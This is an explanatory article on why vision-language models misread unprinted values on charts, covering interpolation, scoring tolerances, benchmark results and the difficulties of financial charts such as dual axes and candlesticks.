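# Why vision-language models struggle to read exact values from charts and to write questions that depend on them

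## What does reading a value off a chart involve?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to ask about photographs, screenshots, scanned pages and charts. Unlike most images, a chart begins as a table of numbers. A plotting program turns each number into a mark, such as a bar of a certain height or a point at a certain position. Value reading means working back from a mark to the number it stands for.

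VLMs reason well over text and can usually tell what a chart is about. They are much less reliable when an answer depends on a value they have to measure from the chart's marks. The same weakness appears when they write questions. Given a financial report with text and charts, they mostly ask about the text.

### From a mark to a number

To find how much product B sold in 2021 from a bar chart of several products' sales over several years, a reader has to find product B's colour in the legend, then find the bar of that colour above 2021. Some charts have one scale on the left and another on the right, so the reader also has to work out which axis applies. The reader then locates two labelled ticks on that axis and works out where the top of the bar lies between them.

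*PlotQA* (Methani, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 28.9 million questions about 224,377 plots, published with a program that reads values off plots step by step. The program draws a box around every element of a plot, then matches each legend name to the nearest colour marker and each bar to the nearest label on the horizontal axis. To get a bar's value, it finds the tick labels just above and just below the bar's top and interpolates between them. *SpaDen* (Ahmed, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition in chart data extraction that divides the work similarly. Competitors match tick labels to pixel positions and legend entries to their markers as separate tasks before extracting any numbers.

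The last step is arithmetic. If ticks with the values v1 and v2 lie at pixel positions p1 and p2, and the mark ends at position p, then on a linear axis

value = v1 + (p − p1) / (p2 − p1) × (v2 − v1)

This works because the plotting program placed everything on the axis by a single rule, position = a × value + b (Sun and Xiao, 2026, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*). The ticks follow the same rule, so two of them are enough to recover a and b. People who digitize plots by hand rely on this too. *EasyNData* (2007), a small program for digitizing plots, has the user click on points with known coordinates before it converts any others.

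Suppose the tick for 0 is at pixel row 400, the tick for 50 is at row 100, and the top of the bar is at row 178. (Image software usually counts pixel rows from the top, so higher marks have smaller numbers.) The bar covers (178 − 400) / (100 − 400) = 0.74 of the distance between the ticks, and 0.74 × 50 is 37. Each unit takes up 6 pixels, so an error of 6 pixels turns 37 into 36 or 38. This error of less than 3% is acceptable for many purposes, but it matters more when finding the difference between this bar and one at 35. An error of one unit on each bar can turn the true difference of 2 into anything from 0 to 4.

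On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the same interpolation applies to the logarithms of the values:

value = v1 × (v2 / v1)^((p − p1) / (p2 − p1))

If the 300-pixel axis of the example ran from 1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, its midpoint would be 10, and the bar would read about 30. Someone who interpolated as if the axis were linear would get 74. A 6-pixel error would change the value by nearly 10% anywhere on this axis, whereas on the original linear axis it changes the value by one unit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PlotGround*, a benchmark built from figures in biology preprints, describe a model that answered 300 for a point whose value was 252.59. The distance between those two values on the axis is only about a thirteenth of the distance between successive powers of ten, yet the answer is 19% too high. The models they tested generally recognized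 a logarithmic axis but had trouble converting a position between two ticks into a number.

Mistakes in measuring are usually graded in this way, but a mistake in matching can produce an error of any size. A reader who picks the wrong colour from the legend will report another product's sales, even if they measure the value precisely.

Reading a value also requires more precision than most image recognition. In ordinary object detection, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is at least about 0.5. Methani and colleagues show a box around a bar that meets this standard, with an overlap of 0.58, but gives a reading of 760 when the true value is 680. People also have trouble with precision, which accounted for most of the errors human annotators made on a sample of PlotQA questions, where they got 80.47%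 right. According to Sun and Xiao, digitizing by hand gives two or three significant figures.

### Printed and unprinted values

Readers can skip all this on the many charts that print the number next to the mark, such as "37%" on a pie slice or "37" above a bar. Such a number is a printed value. A value is unprinted if a reader can find it only by comparing the position or size of a mark with a scale, as with the bar at pixel 178. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *ChartMuseum* and classify reading a printed label as textual, even though the text is part of an image.

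A value printed on a chart doesn't have to be measured. The model has to recognize the characters "3" and "7", just as it would on a scanned letter, and misjudging their position by 6 pixels doesn't change the reading. But it also has to match the number to the right mark. *TerraArt* (2026) tested this on maps and charts in which the label nearest to the element in question belonged to a different element. Nine of twelve models did worse than chance, including GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, which was right about 21% of the time. They read the digits and assigned them to the closest element. The effect appeared on maps, air-pressure charts and scatter plots, but a control experiment removed it for line charts.

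The distinction matters when interpreting older results, especially those on ChartQA, for years the standard test in the field. For *ChartQA*, Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) collected 20,882 real charts from four sources, including the data company Statista and the Pew Research Center. Crowd workers wrote 9,608 questions about them, and a language model generated another 23,111. Few of the human questions asked only for a single value. In a sample of 300, about three quarters required several operations, such as taking a difference or an average. Without the data table behind the chart, the best system Masry and colleagues tested scored 51.84%.

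Three years later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 87.4% on ChartQA. When Tang and colleagues had the same model copy out all the text on each chart without seeing the question, then answer from that text alone, it still got 74.1%. A high ChartQA score is therefore good evidence that a model can find and combine printed values, but only weak evidence that it can measure values that aren't printed.

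### How a VLM handles the image

A VLM has three main parts. The vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, one for each small region. The adapter converts those lists into a form the language model can use. The language model uses them and the question to write the answer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) describes these parts for the models it studies.

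The small regions are called patches. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, a patch is 14 by 14 pixels, and in its successor, Qwen3-VL, it is 16 by 16, according to *VTCBench* (2025). The adapter merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so each token covers a square 28 or 32 pixels wide. A square image 896 pixels wide becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. In the Qwen2.5 design, these tokens join the language model's input alongside the word tokens, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Some other models feed them in through separate layers.

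The model generates its answer as text, piece by piece. Unless it can also run code, no component finds p1 and p2 and applies the formula. The model produces the characters "37" the same way it produces any other text, and any measuring has to happen inside the network.

A model can measure more finely than one patch, because the list of numbers for a patch is long and can record where inside the patch an edge lies. It could therefore tell 35 from 37 in the example, even though a 28-pixel token spans almost five units. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, gave InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, plain synthetic bar charts 448 pixels wide and high, with no values printed on the bars. The vertical axis was about 314 pixels high and ran up to as much as 60, so a single token could cover more than five units. The model still gave the exact whole number for 97.27% of the bars.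 These charts were very clean and had a fixed layout, so the result is weak evidence about crowded charts in reports, but it does show that patch size does not strictly limit precision. Tartaglini and colleagues could even recover the right coordinates of a point from the vision encoder when the model's answer was wrong.

In practice, many systems also shrink large images before they reach the encoder. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models limits standard-tier images to 1,568 pixels on each side and 1,568 tokens in total, with each token covering 28 by 28 pixels. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, and these limits reduce it to roughly 920 by 1,300. An axis 300 pixels high on the scan shrinks to about 112 pixels, which leaves a little over 2 pixels for each unit of the example instead of 6. A higher tier allows about three times as many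 tokens. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* likewise advises against a setting that shrinks images if the task needs precise coordinates. Reading a chart that fills the whole image is therefore a different task from reading the same chart in the corner of a page, even for the same model.

### How to score a reading

Whether a model can read values depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. The strictest rule is exact match, which requires the model's answer to be identical to the recorded one. This suits labels and whole numbers, but it rejects correct answers that are written differently. When two crowd workers answered the same ChartQA question, their answers matched exactly 61% of the time. Masry and colleagues checked 500 cases by hand, ignoring typing errors and differences such as "3$" against "3 dollars", and found 79% agreement. Exact match also treats 36 and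 3 as equally wrong when the recorded answer is 37.

For numbers, most chart benchmarks have instead allowed an error of 5%. Methani and colleagues introduced this margin for PlotQA, on the ground that an exact match is too much to ask for decimals. ChartQA adopted it in 2022, to allow for small inaccuracies in automatic data extraction, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still applies it. An answer passes if

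|answer − key| / |key| ≤ 0.05

If the correct value is 37, any answer from 35.15 to 38.85 passes, and if it is 35, any answer from 33.25 to 36.75 passes. A model could therefore read both bars as 36 and get full marks without detecting that they differ. It could also get full marks by reading the 37 bar as 35.5 and the 35 bar as 36.5, which reverses their order.

The 5% margin also grows with the value. On the example's axis, a reading can be off by 14 pixels for a bar of 48 and still pass, but by only about half a pixel for a bar of 2. On an axis that runs only from 96 to 100, every possible reading passes. The rule makes the least sense for years, since it would accept 1995 for 2008, as *EvoChart* (2024) points out. EvoChart therefore requires exact answers for printed values and keeps the 5% margin for unprinted ones, and *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years.

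The error margin allowed for a correct answer can decide which system looks better. *PlotPick* (2026) compared VLMs with DePlot, an older specialized model that turns a plot into a table. On PlotQA, every VLM's score fell more than DePlot's as the margin shrank from 10% to 1%, and how the two strongest VLMs compared with DePlot depended on using the 5% margin. Zhang and colleagues scored sixteen models from 2026 at both 5% and 2%, and each model scored between 11 and 24 percentage points lower at 2%.

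Many recent benchmarks use another language model to judge whether a response agrees with the answer key, so that wording no longer matters. Tartaglini and colleagues compared their judge with a hand-written rule and found 99% agreement on the answers that the rule could parse. Numeric answers, however, still require a decision about how much error to allow. *SketchVL* (2026) instructs its judge to work out the 5% margin itself, so the scores depend partly on the judge's arithmetic. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by not asking for numbers from unlabelled marks. This makes their scores cleaner, but the scores do not directly test value reading.

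A judge also relies on the answer key. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, the judge never sees the document and is instructed to treat the key as correct. This stops it from inventing answers, but any error in the key becomes an error in the score. Such errors can occur when a chart disagrees with its source data. Zhang and colleagues found eight published figures that did, including one with a bar that ends at about 7.7 where the data give 8.28. They left these figures out of the benchmark. Otherwise, a model that read that bar correctly would have failed under both the 5% rule and a judge.

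### Why writing a question requires reading

A question for a test or a training set needs an answer key. Suppose a model writes "By how much did product B outsell product A in 2021?" about the two bars in the example. To record 2 as the answer, it must read both 37 and 35 off the chart, with the same risk of getting anything from 0 to 4. It also needs a rough reading to word the question, because "outsell" presupposes that B's bar is taller. It could write "How much did product B sell in 2021?" from the labels alone, but it would still have to read the bar to supply the answer.

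The makers of chart benchmarks have mostly avoided this problem by taking the numbers from sources other than the image. Methani and colleagues filled question templates from the data behind their plots. The generated questions in ChartQA came from human-written summaries of the charts, and Masry and colleagues dropped any question whose answer did not appear in the chart's data table. In PlotGround, an AI agent writes the questions but computes each answer from the source data that the scientists deposited with their paper. It reads the figure only as a check, and discards a question if its reading differs from the computed answer by 15% or more. A company's annual report seldom includes the tables behind its charts, so a model writing questions from one has to read any unprinted values off the chart or ask about something the text already states.

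## How well do models read values that are not printed on the chart?

On simple charts, the models of 2024 and 2025 could nearly always pick out the tallest bar but often couldn't give its height. By June 2026, the best model had caught up with people at comparing marks, at least when it could run code. But most tests that require models to give the values themselves have used models from 2025 or earlier, and the best overall scores on two such tests published in 2026 were 80% and 52%.

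### Comparing marks

ChartMuseum tests whether models can reason from a chart's visual features. Thirteen computer science researchers wrote its 1,162 questions about 928 charts from 184 websites, without help from a language model. Each question took about 20 minutes, including a review in which another researcher answered it independently. Every question has at least four possible answers, which rules out yes-or-no guesses.

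Tang and colleagues sort the questions by the reasoning they require. Textual reasoning means copying text off the chart and doing anything with it that a text-only model could, such as arithmetic. Visual reasoning means making inferences that come more easily from looking than from words, such as seeing that two variables in a scatter plot rise together or estimating that an unlabelled bar stands at around 37. Some questions need both kinds of reasoning, and some can be answered with either. For example, one question uses a chart of income and rent in several US cities and asks where rent takes the largest share of income. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided the printed numbers for each city and correctly answered New York. A person can see at a glance that New York's rent bar covers almost all of its income bar.

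The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 1,000 test questions for six of the 21 models.

| Model | Textual | Either | Both needed | Visual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 70.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.9 | 54.3 | 53.4 | 37.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.3 | 42.3 | 35.3 | 30.4 | 38.5 |
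| Bespoke-MiniChart-7B | 54.5 | 41.0 | 32.3 | 26.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 36.3 | 24.8 | 19.4 | 26.8 |

All eleven proprietary models scored between 32 and 42 percentage points lower on visual questions than on textual ones. People did better on the visual questions, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority answer of three people was right 93% of the time. It was right on 56 of the 57 visual questions and 37 of the other 43.

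A transcript of a chart's text is of little help here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 15.2% of questions correctly from the transcript alone, against 61.3% with the image. On ChartQA, the same procedure lowered its score by only 13 points. Longer reasoning before answering didn't help much either, raising the model's overall score from 60.3% to 61.7%.

Tang and colleagues also ran an experiment on plots with no text to copy. They generated histograms, density curves, line charts, scatter plots and violin plots, then asked 13 kinds of questions about them, such as which histograms have a long tail to the left. Each image contained three to nine plots, either side by side or overlaid. They tested only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its accuracy fell steadily in both layouts as the number of histograms rose, and it fell or levelled off on the other chart types. Two researchers who hadn't helped build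 the test answered the same kinds of questions, and their accuracy mostly stayed perfect regardless of the number of plots. The questions concern shapes and spreads, so the experiment doesn't measure value reading directly, but reading values from a crowded chart also requires keeping many marks apart.

Many of the errors on the real charts came from matching a mark to the wrong label or series. In a sample of 50 wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28% involved picking out the wrong object, for instance by legend colour, and another 28% involved misidentifying a position or value, mostly because the model matched a bar or point to the wrong label on the horizontal axis. In three cases the question only required comparing sizes, but the model estimated the values first and got them wrong. Only 6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors involved misidentified values, but in 16% it missed the visual shortcut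 and usually tried to extract numbers or gave up.

ChartMuseum doesn't test precision directly, and a model can answer a comparison question correctly even when it misreads the values. In one example published with the benchmark, a scatter plot places foods by calories per gram and cost per 100 calories, and the question is which meat gives the most weight for five dollars. Gemini 2.5 Pro read ground beef as 2.5 calories per gram and OpenAI's o4-mini read it as 3.0, so at least one of them was off by 9% or more. Both still correctly answered "chicken wing".

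### Length, position, area and colour

*EncQA* (Mukherjee and Ren, 2025) tests reading values and comparing them separately, on the same kinds of charts. It contains 2,076 simple generated charts and 2,250 questions. Each chart shows its values as the positions of dots, the lengths of bars, the areas of circles or squares, or the lightness of a colour. Some questions ask for the value at a given label, and an answer within 5% counts as correct. Others ask which mark is the longest, largest or darkest.

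The next table gives the percentage of values that five models read correctly.

| How the chart shows the value | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | InternVL2-26B | Phi-3.5 Vision | Molmo-7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 54 | 48 | 48 | 72 | 60 |
| Length | 38 | 34 | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| Area | 20 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Colour lightness | 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4o picked out the largest or smallest value between 93% and 100% of the time on all four kinds of charts. When colour represented the values, it identified the darkest or lightest circle every time but gave the correct value for a circle in only 16% of cases. It could evidently distinguish the marks but couldn't reliably convert a mark into a number.

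These scores are even worse than they look. Mukherjee and Ren drew the values from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so someone who answered 50 every time without looking at the chart would be within 5% of the true value about 38% of the time. GPT-4o also scored 38% on bars, and all five models scored lower on area and colour. A score of 38% therefore reflects very little measuring, although it isn't the score to expect from random guessing, since the models didn't know the distribution.

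Area and colour are harder to read than position and length because they have no axis to measure against. A reader has to compare a circle with a few sample circles in a legend, or a shade with a colour scale. Differences in area are also hard to see, since a circle with 5% more area is only about 2.5% wider. People have this difficulty too. Cleveland and McGill's experiments in the 1980s, which Mukherjee and Ren cite, found that people judge ratios most precisely from position. EncQA has no human scores, so it is unclear how much of the weakness on area and colour is specific to models. The results for bars are harder to explain this way, because bars have an axis beside them.

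Larger models and models that reason did not reliably read values better. The three small open models beat GPT-4o and o1 at reading bars, and many scores in the InternVL2 family did not rise between the 2-billion-parameter and 26-billion-parameter versions. o1 reasons before it answers, using between 400 and 8,590 tokens per question, but it did not beat GPT-4o at reading any of the four kinds of marks. It was much better than GPT-4o at questions that require counting objects and then calculating an average.

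GPT-4o had scored 85.7% on ChartQA, even though it couldn't read most of these bars to within the same 5%. The results are compatible because ChartQA relies heavily on printed text, as the previous section showed. An EncQA researcher reviewed all 1,250 human-written questions in the ChartQA test set and found that text on the chart was enough to answer 81% of them.

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and these charts are plainer than most published ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how precisely a current model reads a bar. The difference between how well models compare values and how well they measure them is more likely to persist in newer models, and it matters for any benchmark that consists mostly of comparisons.

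### When one reading depends on another

Engineers often read several values off a plot and then calculate with them. *PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tests models on this task with 450 plots of 15 kinds, including stress-strain curves, pump curves and frequency spectra. A program draws each plot from known settings and uses them to calculate the correct answers. About 40% of the plots are clean, 30% have mild complications such as noise, and 30% have fewer visual aids such as gridlines.

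Each question asks for several numbers. Some are final answers, such as the frequency at which a filter begins to cut off a signal. Others are intermediate readings called checkpoints, such as the height of the curve at that frequency. A model that gets the checkpoints right but the final answer wrong has probably read the plot correctly and miscalculated. If the checkpoints are wrong, the error began in reading the plot. A number passes if it falls within either the fixed or the percentage tolerance set for that quantity.

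In January 2026, Ravishankara ran four models on all 450 plots.

| Model | Numbers within tolerance | Checkpoints within tolerance | Final answers within tolerance | Plots with every final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 76.9% | 81.9% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.2% | 78.9% | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 68.3% | 57.0% | 32.4% |

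Accuracy varied greatly by type of plot, which the averages don't show. All four models got every resistor plot right. These plots show current against voltage as a straight line, and the answer is a single number, the resistance. The models got 72–90% of final answers right on Bode magnitude plots, a common way to show a filter's response, but only 25–50% on frequency spectra.

Models did worst on bandpass filters, which let through a band of frequencies and block the rest. To find the width of the band, a reader locates the peak of the curve, finds the two frequencies at which the curve lies 3 decibels below it, and subtracts one from the other. Models got between 7% and 23% of final answers right on these 30 plots, and no model got every final answer right on any one plot.

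Subtraction explains much of this. Suppose the band runs from 950 to 1,050 hertz, a width of 100. A reader who misreads both ends by 2% in opposite directions will get a width of about 60 or 140. Both readings would pass the usual 5% rule, but the width would be off by about 40%. The bars of 37 and 35 in the previous section posed the same problem.

Compounding errors don't explain the poor results on frequency spectra, though. The final answers there are the frequencies of the tallest and second-tallest peaks, which a reader can get directly from the horizontal axis without any arithmetic. Models seem to have trouble just finding the right peak and placing it precisely.

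The checkpoints are more useful for tracing an error within one kind of plot than for comparing models overall. GPT-4o scored 11 points higher on checkpoints than on final answers, as expected of a model that reads tolerably but calculates badly. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored higher on final answers. That couldn't happen if each final answer depended on all the checkpoints for its plot and the tolerances were equally strict, so the two averages must partly reflect different readings of different difficulty.

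PlotChain's tolerances are meant to match a human reader's precision, but it provides no human scores to confirm that they do. Models were also instructed to return only the numbers, so those that don't reason before answering, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, could not write out their working. They might do better in ordinary use, especially on the bandpass plots.

### Digitizing whole charts

The hardest of these tests requires a model to read every value on a chart. Health agencies often publish counts of cases or deaths over time only as a picture in a report, so researchers who want the numbers have to recover them from the picture. *EpiCurveBench* (Berkane and Majumder, 2026) contains 1,000 such epidemic curves from 37 countries, covering 1849 to 2025. Half of them have more than 156 data points, and one has 8,592. Digitizing a complicated one can take a person up to three hours.

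The publisher provided the underlying data for 900 of the charts. The other 100, chosen for their variety of styles, came without data, so people digitized them by hand with WebPlotDigitizer, a program that works much like EasyNData.

The scoring had to deal with a problem peculiar to long series. If a model copies an entire curve correctly but puts everything one day late, a method that compares the values date by date will mark nearly all of them wrong. Berkane and Majumder instead line up the model's series with the true one in whatever way gives the lowest total cost, keeping both in order. At each step there are three options:

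- pair the next value in one series with the next value in the other, which costs the difference between them as a fraction of the axis range, or a full 1 if the difference exceeds 1% of that range
- skip a value in the model's series, at a cost of 1
- skip a value in the true series, at a cost of 1

The score for a series is then

score = 1 − total cost / (number of pairs + number of skipped values)

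Suppose the true series has 20 daily counts, and a model misses the first, copies the other 19 correctly and adds a false one at the end. The best alignment pairs the 19 correct values and skips the other two, for a score of 1 − 2/21, or about 90%. In one real case, GPT-5.2 read the values correctly but shifted them by one day. This method gave it 95.2%, while an older method that matches values by their labels gave it 46.5%.

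The score allows small shifts in time but not small errors in value. On an axis from 0 to 50, 1% of the range is half a unit, so reading a bar of 37 as 38 counts as completely wrong. A model that read all 20 days one unit too high would usually score close to zero, even though most of its answers might pass the 5% rule. Berkane and Majumder report that the ranking of the models is stable across a wide range of thresholds. A looser threshold would still raise the scores.

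Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 52.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 45.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.0%, and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B at 29.5%. Two specialized systems for extracting data from charts, OneChart and TinyChart, scored 9.4% and 11.4%. The ranking depends on the scoring method. The older label-matching method puts Claude first and gives all four general-purpose models between 18% and 23%.

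Models can score low by leaving out data points as well as by misreading values. On the 900 charts that came with data, some of which have extremely long series, GPT-5.2 lost more to missing data points than to wrong values. The 100 varied charts have shorter series, so they better show how precisely the models read. On those, Gemini lost only 5 of the 100 available points for missing data and 30 for inaccurate values. ExChart likewise found that models can recover the structure of a chart's data table but not its values.

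Two annotators independently digitized each of those 100 charts, and scoring one annotator's series against the other's gave an average of 90.9%. On the same charts, Gemini scored 56.9% without running code and 69.4% when it could use Python to crop and enlarge parts of the image. The annotators used a program that did the interpolation for them, so the gap isn't due only to how well they read the charts by eye, although Gemini could have written code to interpolate too.

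Code didn't reliably help. Across all 1,000 charts, it lowered Gemini's score from 52.3% to 48.0% and Claude's from 42.0% to 40.5%, while GPT-5.2 gained less than a point and Qwen3-VL gained two. When code made things worse, it was usually because the model cropped the chart into pieces that overlapped or left gaps, so the resulting table had duplicate or missing rows.

Gemini scored 72.7% on bar charts and 47.5% on line charts. But the line charts had more than twice as many data points on average, so the difference doesn't show that models read bars more precisely than lines.

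### Do models and people find the same charts hard?

An average score doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions as people. If the model did, a user could guess when to distrust it. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared eight models with people question by question in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*. Their collection, CHART-6, combines 851 questions from six tests. Five come from research on how people read charts, and the sixth is a sample of ChartQA.

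The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4V from 2023, came close to people on a standard multiple-choice test of chart literacy. On 384 bar chart questions that required numerical answers, it was 15 points behind people when the researchers ignored answers in an invalid format, and 37 points behind when they counted those answers as wrong. The gap was especially wide for stacked bars, where most segments don't start at zero, so a reader has to subtract one position from another. GPT-4V did better than people on pie chart questions that required a number.

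For each question, Verma and colleagues calculated how often people answered correctly and how often each model did over ten attempts. They then measured the correlation between the two rates, where 1 would mean that the model and people found the same questions hard. For GPT-4V, the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.55, depending on the test, with invalid answers counted as wrong. Between two random halves of the human participants, it was at least 0.89. How hard people found a question was therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-4V would answer it correctly.

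This result is dated, and newer models solve many questions that GPT-4V could not. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a higher score doesn't show that a model solves the questions the way people do. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether newer models' remaining errors occur where a person would expect them.

### Where the leading models stand

The *ChartMuseum Leaderboard* is out of date. Its leading entries all date from 2025, and newer models perform far better. GPT-5-mini leads with 63.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 63.0% and GPT-5 with 62.9%, and no listed model answers more than 53.7% of the visual questions correctly.

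Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 in its *System Card* of June 2026. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a review of the model's test results posted on the forum LessWrong, it got 85.9% on ChartMuseum without tools and 93.2% when it could run Python. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, got 80.7% and 92.2%. With Python, both models were about level with the human score of 93.0%, which comes from the majority vote of three people on only 100 questions. Individual participants ranged from 76% to 96%, so Mythos 5 with Python did better than some of them. Without Python, it made about twice as many errors as the human majority.

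Python makes much less difference on other tests. It raised Mythos 5's score from 88.9% to 90.7% on LAB-Bench FigQA, a test on figures from biology papers, and from 71.6% to 72.9% on ChartQAPro. Scores on ChartQAPro differ little between recent Claude models, with or without tools. The questions they still get wrong may be very hard, or some of the recorded answers may be wrong.

Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* of September 2026 describes the model as better than earlier ones at coding, knowledge work and scientific reasoning, so the June scores are more likely to understate than overstate what the company's models could do by the autumn.

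Ordinary comparisons on charts are thus close to solved for a model with code, but value reading is not. Newer models score lower at the stricter margin of PlotGround, the benchmark of biology figures from the previous section. The drop means that 11% to 24% of answers, depending on the model, were off by 2 to 5%, which is close enough to pass most chart tests but too far off to compare two similar bars.

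### What a high CharXiv score leaves open

CharXiv is a chart test that laboratories often cite when they announce new models. It contains 2,323 charts from scientific preprints, with descriptive questions about basic chart elements and reasoning questions that combine several elements. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 88.7% on the reasoning questions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Scores above 90% have since become common.

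Some of that progress may not carry over to new questions. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI laboratories, keeps a private, extended version of CharXiv. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.8-Max, scored between 92.1% and 94.6% on the public version but between 82.7% and 82.9% on Mercor's. The highest score on Mercor's version is 86.4%, by Muse Spark 1.1. The models may have seen the public questions during training, or Mercor's questions may be harder. Mercor publishes the two sets of scores side by side without explaining the difference.

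The larger problem is that CharXiv leaves out questions that require reading precise values, according to PolyChartQA, another chart benchmark. PolyChartQA found data retrieval to be the hardest type of question in its own tests. Of the 50 CharXiv questions that Tang and colleagues looked at, half were about extremes, such as which line reaches the highest point. In EncQA, GPT-4o answered this kind of question almost perfectly on charts whose values it mostly couldn't read.

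GPT-5.2 shows how much the two abilities can differ. It got 88.7% on CharXiv's reasoning questions but at most 45.4% on EpiCurveBench. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because EpiCurveBench also penalizes missing data points and treats an error of more than 1% of the axis range as a complete miss. But missing data points account for only part of the loss, since on the 100 varied epidemic curves, GPT-5.2 lost about 30 of the 100 available points to inaccurate values alone.

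## What makes financial charts hard to read?

Charts in company reports often show two kinds of quantities together, such as revenue in dollars and profit margin as a percentage. Others fit years of daily prices into a few hundred pixels, or start the vertical axis far above zero. Each of these features adds a step to reading a value, and a single question about a company's finances often requires reading several values.

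### Two vertical axes

Suppose a chart shows a company's quarterly revenue as bars and its profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) as a line. Revenue uses the left axis, from 0 to 50 million dollars, and margin uses the right axis, from 0 to 20%. Both axes are 300 pixels high. The question is how much profit the company made in the quarter with the highest revenue.

The reader first has to find the tallest bar and ignore the line, which may peak in a different quarter. The legend and axis titles show which axis applies to each series. The tallest bar reaches 74% of the way up its axis, so revenue is 37 million. The line's marker for the same quarter is 60% of the way up its axis, so the margin is 12%. Profit is 37 × 0.12 = 4.44 million.

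| Mark | Height | On the left axis | On the right axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the revenue bar | 74% | **37** | 14.8% |
| Marker on the margin line | 60% | 30 | **12%** |

A reader who measures the marker against the left axis gets 30. Treating that as a 30% margin gives a profit of 11.1 million, two and a half times the true figure. The mistake is easy to miss because many companies have margins of 30%. A reader who uses the right axis but mistakes the top of the bar for the margin gets 14.8% and a profit of 5.48 million. The two are easy to confuse because the marker sits in front of the bar, only 42 pixels below its top.

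Small measuring errors also grow when two readings are multiplied. Someone who reads both marks 6 pixels too high gets 38 million and 12.4%. Each reading would pass the usual 5% rule, but multiplying them gives a profit of 4.71 million, which is 6% too high and fails.

Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected charts from company presentations for *FinChart-Bench*, and 26% of them combine bars with a line, though not all of these need a second axis. Dual axes can confuse people as well. *Automated Visualization Makeovers with LLMs* (2025) lists them among twelve common design errors because arbitrary scales can exaggerate or play down the relationship between two series.

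### Cut-off axes and crowded ones

Many financial charts start the vertical axis above zero to make small changes visible. If an axis runs from 30 to 40, bars of 37 and 35 reach 70% and 50% of its height. The first bar is 40% taller, but its value is less than 6% larger. This helps a reader who interpolates between the ticks, because each unit takes up more pixels than it would if the axis started at zero. But a reader who assumes the axis starts at zero will read the 37 bar as 28, which is 70% of 40.

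Models can extract a chart's axes correctly and still answer questions about it incorrectly. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) examined this on 30 charts with misleading designs. Three small open models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, extracted the axes correctly from 20 to 25 of the charts but gave wrong answers on about three quarters of those. When ticks were unevenly spaced, the models tended to invent evenly spaced ones, which would make interpolated values inaccurate.

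Long time series are also hard to read because they fit many points into few pixels. A year of daily share prices has about 250 points. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, each day gets about 4 pixels, so a 28-pixel visual token covers about seven trading days. The horizontal axis usually labels only months or quarters, so the reader has to estimate both the date and the price from a point's position. *ChartQAPro*, whose charts are not specifically financial, reviewed 150 samples and traced many misread values to crowded charts and to values that weren't printed. Misreading was the main problem for proprietary models, whereas open models also often failed to follow instructions.

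### Candlestick charts

A candlestick chart shows how a price moved, with one mark for each day, week or other period. Each mark shows four prices. The open and close are the prices at the start and end of the period, and the high and low are the highest and lowest prices during it. A thick body runs from the open to the close, and thin lines called wicks extend from it to the high and the low.

If a share opens at 35, falls to 34, climbs to 38 and closes at 37, the candlestick's body runs from 35 to 37 and its wicks reach 34 and 38. If the share instead opened at 37 and closed at 35, with the same high and low, the candlestick would have the same shape. Only the colour distinguishes the two. Western charts usually show rises in green and falls in red, while Chinese charts do the reverse. A reader who applies the wrong convention will report a gain as a loss, even after measuring all four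 prices correctly. Sixty daily candlesticks also encode 240 prices, and many charts add moving averages and a separate panel for trading volume.

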